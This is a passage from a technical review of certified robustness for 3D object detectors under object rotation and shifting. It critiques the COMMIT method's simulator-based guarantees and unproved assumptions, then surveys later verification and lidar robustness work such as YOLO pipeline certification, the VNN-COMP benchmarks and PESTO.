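COMMIT's certificates cover a more realistic motion than the earlier ones, because the simulator produces a new image and a new scan for every angle. From directly behind, the visible outline of a car 4.5 metres long is about 1.8 metres wide. After a 30° turn, the outline is about 1.8·cos 30° + 4.5·sin 30° = 3.8 metres wide, and more than half of that is the car's side. The first scan has almost no points on the side, so rotating the stored points, as 3DCertify and TPC do, turns only the back of the car.

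Rotating or shifting a stored point cloud produces a cloud that the scanner could not have recorded. *Physics-Aware Diffusion for LiDAR Point Cloud Densification* (2026) describes each laser point as a ray direction and a distance along that ray. When the car turns, the scanner's rays keep their directions and the distances change, whereas rotated stored points end up between the rays. Shifting the cloud to change the car's distance causes a similar mismatch. At 15 metres, a car catches only about (10/15)² = 44% of the rays it catches at 10 metres, but a shifted cloud keeps all its points.

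Detection is much easier in the simulator than on real roads. All five detectors reached an average precision, the standard detection score, of 100% on the simulated data. On KITTI, a benchmark of real driving scenes, MonoCon reached 19.0% and the others between 78.4% and 85.9%. The *COMMIT Certifying Robust Supplementary Material* justifies using the simulator by citing earlier work in which performance in CARLA matched performance in the real world. MonoCon's drop on KITTI suggests that this doesn't hold for detection.

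### The unproved step between grid scenes

TPC can calculate how far a taper moves the points between two grid parameters, because tapering has a formula. A simulator only returns scenes, so Huang and colleagues rely on a fine partition assumption for the angles between grid parameters. They assume that no two scenes within a small enough step are further apart than the scenes at its two ends. They say this is hard to prove, and they test it by experiment.

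The assumption is easy to prove for stored points that rotate about an axis, because the distance between the clouds at angles a and b is proportional to sin(|a − b|/2), which grows with the gap between the angles up to 180°. It can fail for new scans. Suppose a laser ray hits the car at both ends of a step, but halfway through the step it passes a wheel and hits a wall ten metres behind. The two end scans are almost identical, but one point in the middle scan is ten metres from its position in the other two.

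The assumption also implies only that some small enough step exists, so 0.1° may not be small enough. To test the assumption, Huang and colleagues compared images at random pairs of angles within an interval with the images at its ends. According to the text, the intervals for rotation were 0.06° wide, narrower than the steps in the certificates. The images came from six places, and the test included no laser scans, where sudden jumps are more likely.

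Laser scans raise a second problem, because the distance Mp depends on how the points of one scan are paired with those of the next. The 2024 version gives neither a pairing rule nor any values of Mp. The obvious rule pairs points from the same ray. As the car turns by 60° in total, its outline sweeps across many rays, and some of them must switch from hitting the car to hitting whatever lies behind it. If the coordinates are in metres, a single jump of more than 0.59 metres rules out a certificate. Yet FocalsConv's 100% requires all 37,200 steps to stay within that limit. Either Huang and colleagues paired the points differently, or their calculation missed these jumps.

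This guarantee is therefore weaker than TPC's guarantee for tapering. It holds only if the unproved assumption is true at a step of 0.1° and the distances between scans are correct. Otherwise, the certified figures are closer to the results of a dense test with a safety margin.

### Later work on detectors and motion

No certificate for a 3D detector against object motion appears to have been published since COMMIT. *MMCert*, from the same year as COMMIT, certifies models that take several kinds of input, but against bounded changes to each input rather than motion.

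Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, verify all of YOLO, a widely used family of image detectors, including the last step, which removes duplicate boxes. They estimate that even basic bound propagation through a full-size YOLO network could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory, so they rely on sampling instead. Unlike smoothing, their method leaves the detector unchanged. But it guarantees only that the detector still finds the object under a large share of random perturbations, so rare ones may still make it fail. The perturbations are small changes to the pixels, not movements of the object.

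Deterministic verifiers still work at a much smaller scale. The object-detection benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a shrunken YOLOv2 on 52 × 52 pixel images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a camera-motion benchmark in which a classifier's label must stay the same while the camera turns by amounts such as 0.00025° or moves by 0.00001 metres. COMMIT's limit of 30° is 120,000 times that angle.

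Research on lidar data has mostly tested detectors rather than certified them. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) attacks detectors on two real driving datasets, nuScenes and Waymo. Detectors that divide the scene into vertical columns withstand small shifts of the points but are vulnerable to added points.

*PESTO* (2026) provides worst-case guarantees on real laser scans, but for a different task, estimating the rotation and shift that align two scans of the same scene. It bounds the error of that estimate even when the scans overlap little. It uses no neural network, so it avoids the layer-by-layer analysis that limits 3DCertify.
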